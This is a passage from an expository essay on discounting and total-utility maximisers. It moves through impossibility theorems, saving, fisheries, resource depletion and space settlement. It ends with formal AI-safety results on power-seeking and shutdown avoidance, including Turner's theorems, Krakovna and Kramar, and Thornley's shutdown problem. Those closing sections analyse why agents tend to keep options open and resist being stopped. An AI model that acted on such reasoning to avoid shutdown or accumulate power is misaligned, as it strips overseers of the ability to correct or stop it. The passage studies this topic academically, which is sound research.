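Limits on time and limits on amount have different effects in the waiting problem. If the total maximiser must consume by step 200, it waits until step 200 and gets about 17,300 units. If the asset cannot grow beyond 1,000 units, it reaches that size at step 142. The total maximiser waits until then, but every later date is equally good, so it has no reason to consume at step 142 rather than step 10,000. A slight risk of losing the asset would make step 142 the best date. An upper limit does not give the agent a best date if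 the reward can only approach it, as with Hutter's reward of (k−1)/k, which keeps rising towards 1 as k grows.

A deadline must also stay at the same point in time. Hutter mentions that chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and warns that an agent with such a moving horizon may keep changing its plan. An agent that owns the growing asset and always looks ten steps ahead would plan at every step to consume ten steps later, so it would never consume.

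A total maximiser may keep waiting even if it knows that the future will end at some point. A 1 per cent chance of being stopped at each step affects the owner's choice in the same way as δ = 0.99, so the total maximiser keeps waiting, and it will almost surely be stopped before it consumes anything. It would consume at once only if the risk were above about 4.8 per cent.

Ord adds that infinite values easily return even when the future is almost certainly finite. Suppose the chance of being stopped is the same at every step, but the agent knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 1 per cent, with every value equally likely. The possibilities between 0.5 and 1 per cent contribute about 69 steps to the agent's expected lifetime. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent are half as likely but give lifetimes twice as long, so they contribute another 69, and each further halving of the range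 adds the same amount. So the expected lifetime is infinite, even though the agent will almost surely be stopped. An agent therefore needs to be confident about where a finite limit is before it can rely on one.

### Conditions that cannot hold together

Each of these substitutes gives something up, and a series of theorems shows that some loss is unavoidable. They concern four conditions on a ranking of endless utility streams:

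- equal treatment: swapping the utilities of two steps makes no difference
- sensitivity: raising utility at one step, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better
- continuity: very small changes in utility cannot cause a sudden change in the ranking
- completeness: for any two streams, one is better or they are equally good

Tjalling Koopmans published the first of these theorems in 1960, and *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) sets out a later version. Koopmans assumed a complete and continuous ranking in which the first step sometimes matters and higher utility at every step is never worse. He also assumed that the ranking of what happens in the first step or two doesn't depend on the rest of the stream. His last assumption was that if two streams start with the same utility, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change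 their ranking. He proved that any such ranking is a discounted sum, with δ strictly between 0 and 1. Koopmans would have preferred equal treatment on ethical grounds, but he gave it up to keep the other conditions.

A total maximiser has a good reason to reject continuity instead. One stream might give 1 unit now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and 0.001 units at every later step. The second stream's running total overtakes the first's after a thousand steps, and it would still do so eventually if the later amount were a millionth or a billionth of a unit. If the later amount were exactly zero, the first stream would be better. The ranking therefore changes abruptly at zero, as it should if small amounts can add up forever. Mintz-Woo reports that the philosopher John Broome took Koopmans's result as a reason to reject continuity rather than to accept discounting.

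Peter Diamond proved in 1965, crediting the result to Menahem Yaari, that no complete ranking combines continuity, sensitivity and equal treatment. To see why, consider a stream that begins with 0 and then climbs from 0 to 1 again and again, in ever smaller steps: 0, 1, then 0, ½, 1, then 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, and so on. Suppose the final 1 of the climb with a hundred steps moves to the start of the stream, the rest of that climb shifts one place later, and the stream's original first 0 goes to the bottom of that climb.

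This reorders only finitely many utilities, so by equal treatment the new stream is exactly as good as the old one. The new stream also never differs by more than 0.01 from the old stream with its first utility raised from 0 to 1, and longer climbs make the difference as small as one likes. By continuity, raising the first utility from 0 to 1 therefore adds no value, which contradicts sensitivity. Anyone who keeps continuity and sensitivity, as Diamond did, must give up equal treatment.

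Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no assignment of real numbers to streams satisfies both equal treatment and sensitivity. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007), Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero proved that no assignment of real numbers reproduces the overtaking criterion either. Ord avoids both results because his values are not real numbers.

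The remaining option is to rank endless futures without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking with equal treatment and sensitivity exists, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed by different routes that this is unavoidable, so nobody can write down a rule for such a ranking. Zame notes that the result applies equally to a single perfectly patient agent. Lauwers concludes that a ranking can have only two of equal treatment, sensitivity and completeness in practice, and he would give up completeness, as the overtaking criterion does.

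Zame also argued that any ranking with equal treatment must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict order. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample, a ranking with equal treatment that strictly orders almost every pair. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, so even this ranking has no explicit description and an agent could not use it to choose.

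Other economists keep equal treatment and numerical scores but weaken sensitivity. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) requires a higher score only when a stream is better at all but finitely many steps. Such scores exist for some sets of utility levels. If there are only finitely many levels, for instance, one can score a stream by the lowest level that occurs infinitely often. As with average reward, no finite number of improvements changes the score.

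### What a total maximiser would do

The table shows how the substitutes change the choices of a total maximiser.

| Options | Overtaking | Average reward | Deadline at step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step, or 2 per step | 2 per step | 2 per step | 2 per step |
| 1 per step, or nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 per step | starts at once | indifferent | starts at once |
| 1 per step, or nothing for 1,000 steps and then 2 per step | accepts the empty steps | accepts the empty steps | takes 1 per step |
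| Asset that grows 5% per step | no best date, but any date beats never | indifferent, even to never consuming | consumes at step 1,500 |

An agent's choice is most predictable when one option has a higher long-run average reward than another, because the gap between their running totals then eventually grows without limit. An agent will choose that option whether it uses the overtaking criterion, maximises average reward, maximises the total up to a late enough deadline, or discounts with δ close enough to 1. If the averages are equal but one running total stays ahead by a fixed amount, the agent that maximises the average is indifferent, while the others still choose the option that is ahead. Their choices differ more seriously when the running totals keep crossing or when the deadline comes too early for the better option to catch up.

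A total maximiser with an endless future will therefore accept any finite loss in exchange for a permanent gain, however small. It would give up a million units now for an extra 0.001 at every later step, even though recovering the loss would take a billion steps. A discounting agent with δ = 0.99 would give up less than 0.1 units for the same gain. A total maximiser with a deadline would make the sacrifice only if it had more than a billion steps left.

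## Saving, using up and gathering resources

An agent that saves consumes less today, invests the difference and has more to consume later. How much it saves depends on the return it can earn, how quickly extra consumption loses value as the agent grows richer, and its discount rate ρ.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose an agent gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return r, so that it can consume 1 + r units more next year. The sacrifice costs it u′(c₀), the utility of one more unit when it already consumes c₀. Each extra unit next year adds u′(c₁), which counts for δu′(c₁) today. If the agent already has the best plan, moving a little consumption from one year to the other cannot improve it, so the loss and the gain must be equal:

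u′(c₀) = δ(1 + r)u′(c₁)

If consumption grows at rate g, an extra unit adds less utility next year than this year, by a proportion of about ηg, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Discounting takes off a further proportion of about ρ. The return has to make up for both, which gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Rearranging the rule gives the growth rate of consumption that the agent will choose, g = (r − ρ)/η. The table shows this rate for agents that each have wealth of 100, earn 5 per cent a year and have η = 1.5.

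| ρ | Yearly consumption at the start | Growth of consumption | Yearly consumption after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total maximiser) | 1.7 | 3.3% | 8.8 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 2% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 5.0 | none | 5.0 |
| 8% | 7.0 | −2% | 2.6 |

The total maximiser at first consumes a third as much as the agent with ρ = 5 per cent, but overtakes it after 33 years and stays ahead. Each agent's wealth grows or shrinks at the same rate as its consumption, so the most patient agent ends up owning nearly everything. If η were 1 or less, the total maximiser would have no best plan, because saving still more would always raise the total eventually.

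### How much capital an economy builds up

A whole economy can't keep earning 5 per cent however much it invests, because each extra machine adds less output than the last. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, shows that if the labour force and technology stay the same, a planner with discount rate ρ would build up capital until its return, net of depreciation, fell to ρ. Consumption then stops growing, so g is zero and the Ramsey rule reduces to r = ρ.

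For example, let yearly output be the cube root of the capital stock k, and let 5 per cent of capital wear out each year. An extra unit of capital adds (1/3)k^(−2/3) to output and 0.05 to depreciation, so capital settles where

(1/3)k^(−2/3) − 0.05 = ρ

From then on, the economy saves just enough to replace what wears out.

| ρ | Share of output saved | Capital | Yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
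| 0 (total maximiser) | one third | 17.2 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 28% | 13.1 | 1.70 |
| 5% | one sixth | 6.1 | 1.52 |
| 10% | one ninth | 3.3 | 1.33 |

The total maximiser ends up with nearly three times as much capital as the planner with ρ = 5 per cent, but consumes only 13 per cent more. The last units of capital add little to consumption, which is also why a planner with ρ = 1 per cent consumes almost as much as the total maximiser in the long run.

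Building up the capital is the difficult part. Suppose the economy has settled under an agent that discounts at ρ = 5 per cent, and a total maximiser with η = 3 takes over. Its best plan is to save exactly a third of output from the first day. Consumption drops by 20 per cent, takes about 25 years to recover and then climbs towards 1.72. The people who consume less at first may not live to see the gain.

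Total utility is infinite on this path. Ramsey avoided the problem by minimising the sum of the shortfalls from the highest utility that the economy could sustain. He rejected discounting outright, but Koopmans preferred to find out what a discount rate would make a planner do before judging it. In his contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans called such exercises "logical experiments".

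One of his experiments adds a population that grows by 3 per cent a year, with each person's utility counting equally. No plan is optimal unless the utility discount rate, ρ, is at least 3 per cent. If the planner instead keeps ρ at zero and plans for only a century, the optimal plan uses up all the capital and concentrates consumption near the end. So an agent that maximises total utility saves for the distant future only if its total includes the utility of people living then.

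### A sole owner and a fish stock

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a private owner of a fishery might find it most profitable to fish the stock to extinction. Before the 1970s, some economists thought that a private owner would protect a fishery out of self-interest. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, trace this view to a 1962 study by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner, who held that no sole owner would reduce a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high the discount rate.

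In the simplest version of the model, the price of fish is constant and catching them costs nothing. A stock of x tonnes grows by rx(1 − x/G) tonnes a year. Here r is the growth rate of a very small stock, and G is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. Leaving one more tonne in the sea adds r(1 − 2x/G) tonnes a year to the sustainable catch. The owner leaves fish in the sea as long as this rate is above ρ, so it keeps a stock of

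x = (G/2)(1 − ρ/r)

Suppose r is 5 per cent and the sea holds 100,000 tonnes, its full capacity. An owner who maximises total utility takes 50,000 tonnes at once and then catches the yearly growth. An owner with a discount rate of ρ = 2.5 per cent takes 75,000 tonnes at once, and one with ρ = 5 per cent takes everything. The table compares the three plans in tonnes.

| Stock kept | First catch | Yearly catch afterwards | Value at ρ = 2.5% | Value at ρ = 5% | Total over 200 years |
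|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,250 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| 25,000 | 75,000 | 937.5 | 112,500 | 93,750 | 262,500 |
| none | 100,000 | none | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The total maximiser takes 40 years to catch as much as the owner who empties the sea, so it would also empty the sea if it had a deadline of less than 40 years.

Even an impatient owner will stop fishing if the stock is below the level it prefers. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, show that the owner should bring the stock to its preferred level as fast as possible, whether the stock starts above or below it. If earlier overfishing has left only 10,000 tonnes, an owner with ρ = 2.5 per cent stops fishing for 22 years to let the stock reach 25,000 tonnes. The total maximiser stops for 44 years because it prefers a larger stock.

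Clark's own condition for extinction was stricter, because it also covered costs that vary with the stock. The last fish must sell for more than it costs to catch, and the discount rate ρ must be above roughly twice the growth rate r. In his example, a blue whale population grows at 10 per cent a year, and extinction would be the most profitable plan if the discount rate were above 21 per cent.

The discount rate in these models applies to money, so an owner can have a high one without being impatient. A total maximiser would also empty a sea where fish multiply at 5 per cent if it valued them only for the money and could earn 6 per cent by selling them and investing the proceeds. *The economics of species extinction* (Fraser, Roberts and Brock, 2023) quotes the economist Timothy Swanson's summary that people let a species die out when they see it as "an inferior asset". Extinction is therefore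 weak evidence that the owner discounts utility. An owner that valued the living animals for their own sake would stop fishing sooner at any discount rate.

### What can save the last fish

Fish usually become harder to find as they become rarer. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, used this point against a model by Vernon Smith in which it could be best to drive any species extinct if it grew slowly enough. Sinn assumed that each worker's catch falls towards zero as the stock does. The cost of catching one more fish then rises without limit, so the owner stops at some stock size, whatever its discount rate.

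The effect on the preferred stock can be large. Suppose that cost per fish is inversely proportional to the stock, and that the owner just breaks even when the stock is at 20 per cent of capacity. With r still at 5 per cent, it keeps the following stocks, as a share of capacity:

| ρ | No harvesting cost | Cost rises as the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total maximiser) | 50% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 25% | 46% |
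| 5% | none | 37% |
| 10% | none | 29% |

Even the total maximiser keeps more fish, because a dense stock is cheaper to harvest. As ρ rises, the stock falls towards 20 per cent but never below it.

This protection is weak for species that gather in schools or herds. Sinn gives the Peruvian anchovy as a possible example, since boats may catch it easily until almost none are left, and he accepts Clark's result for such cases. The protection also fails if a species needs a minimum population to survive and fishing is still profitable below that number. The remaining fish then die out even if the owner stops fishing.

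*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that the initial size of a stock can matter more than the discount rate. A fish stock just above its minimum viable population grows so slowly that its owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch. If the stock starts close enough to that minimum, and fishing below it is still profitable, an owner with any positive discount rate prefers to take the existing fish rather than wait. A total maximiser with an endless future would wait, because a permanent yearly catch eventually adds up to more than any single catch.

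A large initial stock can instead protect a species from a very impatient owner. An earlier paper that Cropper co-wrote, *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979), found that at high interest rates extinction was the best plan only if the initial stock was small. Unlike in Clark's simple model, each extra tonne harvested in a year brings less benefit than the one before. Suppose the owner of the 100,000-tonne fishery has no use for more than 1,000 tonnes a year. Even a myopic owner then takes only 1,000. If the stock starts above about 27,600 tonnes, it can sustain that catch and eventually settles near 72,400. If it starts below 27,600, the same catch destroys it.

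Economists still disagree about how often an owner would choose extinction in practice. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, estimated the most profitable stock for four fisheries, including the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, it was larger than the stock that gives the largest sustainable catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that some owners would still have reason to exterminate a stock. In a comment on that paper, Grafton and colleagues answered that a large stock can be the most profitable even if the discount rate is far above a very low growth rate. In the cost model used for the table, too, an owner that breaks even at 40 per cent of capacity instead of 20 keeps the stock at half of capacity when ρ is 10 per cent, twice the growth rate.

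The dispute then turned to how the catch responds to fishing effort and to the size of the stock. Clark showed that extinction is never the best plan when α + β is above 1, where α is the percentage rise in the catch from 1 per cent more effort and β is the percentage rise from 1 per cent more fish. When the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the best plan. Munro and Sumaila report that, for one of the four fisheries, the estimates from Grafton and colleagues add up to exactly 1. Extinction could therefore be the best plan for that fishery, but the estimates don't show whether its actual prices and costs make it so. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010), in *Maximum economic yield*, also considered discount rates above the growth rate, and concluded that the most profitable stock is a sustainable target under a wide range of conditions.

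The historical record suggests that hunting alone rarely drives a species extinct. Fraser and colleagues report that many researchers think harvesting is dangerous mainly when combined with other pressures, such as habitat loss. One study they cite found that Tasmania's bounty scheme was unlikely to have wiped out the thylacine. Australian campaigns to eradicate introduced animals also seldom eliminate them, even though the people running the campaigns have no reason to preserve a stock.

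### A resource that does not grow back

The owner of a mineral or fossil fuel can decide only when to use it. Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, considers a resource that people need to live, that has no substitute and that costs nothing to extract. The population is constant, needs a minimum amount of the resource each year, and dies when it runs out. Utility is zero at the minimum and rises at a decreasing rate above it.

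A total maximiser uses the same amount every year, choosing the level that gives the most utility per unit of resource. This is more than people need to survive, so even a total maximiser doesn't make humanity last as long as possible. An agent with a positive discount rate ρ consumes more at first and then gradually less. Along its best path, the utility of an extra unit rises at the rate ρ, which offsets the discount. Its consumption falls to the total maximiser's level just as the resource runs out.

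For example, suppose the minimum is 1 unit a year, the stock is 200 units, and yearly utility is the square root of consumption above the minimum.

| ρ | Use at the start | Use at the end | Years until exhaustion | Undiscounted total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total maximiser) | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 2 | 65 | 92 |
| 5% | 19.1 | 2 | 29 | 65 |

A discount rate of 1 per cent brings the end forward by 35 years but lowers total utility by only 8 per cent, because the people who do live consume more. Neither agent would choose to use the minimum of 1 unit a year, which would keep people alive for 200 years at zero utility.

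Koopmans did not think the model was realistic. In his Nobel lecture, he left it to scientists and engineers to judge whether any such resource will run out before people find a substitute. He also described a model by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which a substitute arrives at an unknown date. If the substitute would make all existing capital worthless, the uncertainty has the same effect as a higher discount rate until the substitute arrives. A total maximiser that expects such a breakthrough therefore has reason to use its stock faster.

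### When extraction needs investment

In the examples so far, an impatient owner could take the resource at once, without first paying for a mine or a fleet. When it has to pay for these first, impatience can lead it to leave more of the resource untouched. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open and earns 10 a year for twenty years. The total maximiser opens it because the earnings add up to 200. An agent with ρ = 10 per cent values those earnings at only 85, so it leaves the ore in the ground.

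Fishing boats involve the same trade-off. In the model by Clark and colleagues, an owner who can resell boats at their purchase price still bears a yearly cost for each one, equal to its price times the sum of the discount rate ρ and the depreciation rate. A higher ρ gives the owner less reason to leave fish for later, but also makes boats more expensive to hold.

To see the combined effect, suppose the owner would break even with the stock at 5 per cent of capacity if it paid only for fuel and crew. Boats wear out at 10 per cent a year, and each percentage point of depreciation or discounting raises the break-even stock by 1.5 percentage points. The growth rate r is again 5 per cent.

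| ρ | Break-even stock | Stock kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total maximiser) | 20% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 24% | 49% |
| 5% | 28% | 45% |
| 10% | 35% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 55% |

A fishery owner who discounts future utility more heavily leaves fewer fish in the water, as long as the discount rate ρ is no more than several per cent. Above that, an owner with a higher rate leaves more fish, because they buy fewer boats.

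When an owner cannot resell the boats it has, their price is already spent, so only the cost of fuel and crew matters in deciding how much to fish. Clark and colleagues show that such an owner prefers to keep a smaller stock of fish than one that can resell its boats. An impatient agent that inherits a fleet may therefore deplete a fishery that it would never have paid to develop.

Impatience therefore lowers investment, but its effect on extraction depends on how much the agent must invest first. An impatient agent tends to take more of the resources already within reach and to invest less in reaching others, but neither tendency means that it wants fewer resources.

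### Spreading through space

Expansion through space takes investment and a long wait. If an agent spreads outwards in all directions at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time. The utility it can get each year may grow in the same way, so a discounting agent gives year t a weight proportional to

t³e^(−ρt)

At first the cube grows faster than the exponential shrinks, so their product rises until t = 3/ρ and then falls towards zero. With ρ = 1 per cent a year, the peak comes after 300 years, and about three millionths of the total value lies beyond year 2,000. For a total maximiser, each year is worth more than the last as long as expansion continues.

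Phil Goetz used this kind of calculation in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, to argue that discounting agents have little reason to leave their planet. He imagined a civilisation that spreads at the speed of light from the centre of a flat galaxy and uses everything it reaches with perfect efficiency, so its resources grow roughly with the square of time. He based the discount rate on investment returns, which he said double money about every ten years. Physics limits how much utility a region of space can provide, so growth has to come from new territory. That territory grows only as a power of time, and an exponential discount eventually outweighs any such growth.

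Goetz's mathematics is right in the long run, but he reversed one figure. He put only 3.3 per cent of the value after the first ten years, whereas his formula puts 96.7 per cent there. About 97 per cent of the value falls within the first century. His conclusion is stronger for minds that run 100 times as fast and discount by their own sense of time, because nearly all the value then falls within ten years.

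Even so, an agent with a short horizon can still have reason to expand. Suppose there are 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, roughly the density near the Sun, and each star yields 1 unit of utility a year. With ρ = 1 per cent, the home star is worth 100 units. Expanding at nearly the speed of light adds about 10 million, so the agent would make large sacrifices to start. Expanding at a hundredth of that speed adds only about 10 units. An impatient agent may therefore be eager to expand if it can travel fast without using many resources, but it has little reason to expand slowly.

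Commenters on the post also objected that investment returns are poor evidence about time preference, since even someone who only wanted to buy something in the distant future would compare investments at the market rate. Others suggested that people discount the future because they may not live to see it, or pointed to savings for grandchildren as a sign that people care about the future. Goetz replied that any non-exponential discounting would be inconsistent. That is too strong, since power discounting and equal weighting are also time-consistent. Under power discounting with β = 2, the cube of time outweighs the discount, so the value of each year keeps rising.

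Goetz allowed two exceptions. Carl Shulman suggested the first, a loophole in physics that would let an agent keep expanding exponentially. The second is knowledge that keeps raising the utility of each star exponentially forever. In either case, growth might exceed the discount rate, ρ. A discounting agent would then care about the distant future for the same reason it keeps an asset that grows faster than ρ.

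### Safety before speed

A total maximiser seems to have a strong reason to hurry into space, because the energy of every star that burns unused is lost. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, means losing the chance of at least 100 trillion human lives.

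Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who wants to maximise total utility should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Discounting reverses the priority of safety over speed. Suppose the chance of reaching the stars safely is 90 per cent, and a delay would raise it to 91 per cent. If the resources would otherwise last a billion years, a total maximiser would accept a delay of up to about 11 million years. An agent that discounts future utility at 1 per cent a year would accept up to about 13 months.

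The argument for patience depends on waiting being safe. If civilisation faced a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction in each year of delay, the total maximiser would wait only about 11 years for the same improvement. It would still prefer safety to speed, but acting sooner would now avoid some of the risk.

### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed a much longer delay to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather, is that advanced civilisations have gathered resources and are now waiting for the universe to cool.

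The idea depends on Landauer's principle, which is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. This minimum is proportional to the temperature at which the computer gives off its waste heat. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and its temperature will keep falling as the universe expands. Sandberg and his co-authors calculated that a civilisation could perform about 10^30 times as many computations with the same energy if it waited until the far future.

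A given store of energy can power more computation as the universe cools, and this gain continues for over a trillion years before it stops. An agent that values computation and maximises total utility should therefore wait to use its energy, unless the risk of losing it is too high. But the gain is extremely slow, since the temperature takes around ten billion years to halve. A discount rate of one ten-billionth a year would be enough to make an agent use its energy at once.

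Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the physics behind this calculation in a 2019 comment. They pointed out that it assumes a computer can get rid of its waste entropy, the disorder that erasing information produces, only by releasing it into the cold background of space. The universe today contains many systems far from maximum entropy, and a civilisation can transfer the disorder to them instead. Each bit of entropy these systems can absorb allows it to erase one bit of information, and waiting for a colder universe does not improve that rate.

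If they are right, a total maximiser gains no computation by waiting, and loses none as long as its store is secure. It still has reason to gather matter early, because stars are using up their fuel and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A discounting agent would gather only what it could use soon, and would start using it immediately.

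## Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Money, energy and the freedom to choose what to do next are useful for many different goals, so some AI researchers expect artificial agents with very different goals to keep their options open. They also expect these agents to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has stopped running can't pursue most goals. The benefits of keeping an option open usually come later, so an agent's patience affects how much it will give up to do so.

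### Power as achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their model, a goal assigns a reward to each state of a Markov decision process. To measure the power of a state, they work out the highest discounted sum of rewards that an agent could earn from there under each goal. They leave out the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and average the results. Multiplying by (1−δ)/δ then turns the sum into an amount per step and keeps it finite as δ approaches 1:

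power of s = (1−δ)/δ × average over goals of (highest discounted sum from s − reward of s)

In the main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down. Left and right each lead through a doorway into a room with two corners, and the agent can't leave the room once it enters. In the right room, it can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner and must leave the other after one step. Shutdown leads to a state that the agent never leaves.

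Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. From a corner of the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever corner pays more. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so that corner has a power of 2/3. The left-hand corner where the agent can stay has a power of

(2/3 + δ/2)/(1 + δ)

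because if the other corner pays more, the agent can be there only every other step. This is almost 2/3 for a myopic agent, 0.61 at δ = 0.5 and 0.58 for a perfectly patient agent. The restriction on the left costs a myopic agent almost nothing, and it costs more as patience rises.

These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only possible goal were to reach the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any goal and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that most goals favour right over left if, for any starting goal, at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left.

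### The result that holds at every δ

If a goal makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching right-hand states reverses the preference. The agent can then earn on the right everything it could have earned on the left. Each goal that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left. This holds for any δ, because the swapped rewards arrive at the same steps. Turner and colleagues prove this for any two branches where one contains a copy of the other and the agent can't reach either by another route.

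The condition is hard to meet, and the shutdown branch in this example does not meet it. The agent enters the shutdown state at the next step and stays there, but it must pass through a doorway before it can settle in a corner, so neither room contains an exact copy of the shutdown branch. A count shows that the result does not also cover shutdown here, although Thorstad (2026) takes it to in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophical critique of such theorems.

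There are 28 ways to give two of the eight states a reward of 0 and the other six a reward of 1. At every δ between 0 and 1, seven of these make shutdown optimal and going right not, while six do the reverse. For an agent that maximises average reward, the counts are one for shutdown and seven for going right, because a single step without reward in the doorway doesn't change the average.

### Larger sets of end states

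Turner and colleagues have a separate theorem for agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state or cycle of states it ends up in. If one set of possible endings contains a copy of another, the best ending for most goals is in the larger set. Shutdown is only one ending, so avoiding it is better for most goals when the agent could stay in several other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that dies at once reaches a single "game over" state, while one that survives can still reach thousands of others. If shutdown were one of a thousand states an agent could settle in, and each state had a different reward, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one in a thousand of the ways to assign those rewards to the states.

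A discounting agent's choice also depends on how soon it reaches a reward. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 3 per step, the left-hand corners 2, the right-hand corners 1 and the doorways 0. The agent shuts down. If shutdown and a right-hand corner swap rewards, an agent that maximises average reward goes right, but a discounting agent does so only if δ is above 1/3, because it has to wait a step for the 3. If shutdown instead swaps rewards with the left-hand corner where the agent can stay, the discounting agent goes left only if δ is above 2/3, so at δ = 0.5 it still shuts down.

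Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect this theorem with choices at δ close to 1. Blackwell's theorem supplies part of the connection, since it implies that an agent with δ close enough to 1 takes the branch with the higher average reward unless the branches tie. The 28 cases above are exceptions because their branches tie. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), extended the results to many agents that don't choose optimally.

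Thorstad objects that counting rearrangements of rewards reveals little about how a particular agent will behave, because the agent acts on the rewards it has. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorems, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland. If agents behaved this way, designers could easily make them safe. If agents would instead recognise that the dream states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what they will choose.

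This is a sound objection to reading the counts as probabilities, because the counts depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. But whatever the count, an agent that must act in the future to achieve its goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. Thorstad also points out that power in this sense could be useful to an agent trying to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when δ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They have not proved this, and they say that nobody yet has a formal understanding of when seeking power disempowers others.

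### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent's goal isn't random, because training rules out many possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that behaves optimally throughout training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training doesn't limit what their rewards could be.

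In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice, and the agent could visit another state more than once on average, even after discounting later visits. That state must then have a lower reward than shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly and no longer shuts down. The new goal fits the training just as well as the old one. With n such states, these swaps turn each goal that favours shutdown into n goals that don't, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent for nine states.

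The discount factor δ determines which states count. If the agent reaches a state d steps later than it would have shut down and then stays there forever, its discounted number of visits is δ^d/(1−δ). The state counts only if this number is above 1, which requires δ to be above 0.5 for a delay of one step, 0.835 for ten steps and 0.967 for a hundred. As the agent becomes more patient, more of the distant states count and the guaranteed share of goals rises. The model also assumes that no reward is negative. If every step of operation had a negative reward and shutdown had a reward of zero, a more patient agent would have more reason to shut down.

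Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even though that situation is new. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour some shutdown requests may honour unfamiliar ones. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list this among the assumptions they would like to relax.

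The paper cites evidence that agents can learn the wrong goal. In a video game called CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but it doesn't show that all the remaining goals are equally likely. Without that assumption, n/(n+1) has no clear meaning as a probability. Patience still determines which distant rewards can outweigh shutdown.

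### Paying to influence a shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, does without random goals and starts from conditions on an agent's preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His Third Theorem shows how patience can conflict with the second requirement. It applies to an agent that meets these conditions:

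- its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available
- it is indifferent between two utility streams that have the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown
- for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- in at least one case, it would give up an amount e now for ke later, and would refuse an extra e now if that cost it le later

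The last condition expresses the agent's patience. The more patient the agent is, the smaller k and l can be. For a discounting agent and a delay of n steps, k and l each need to be only slightly above 1/δ^n.

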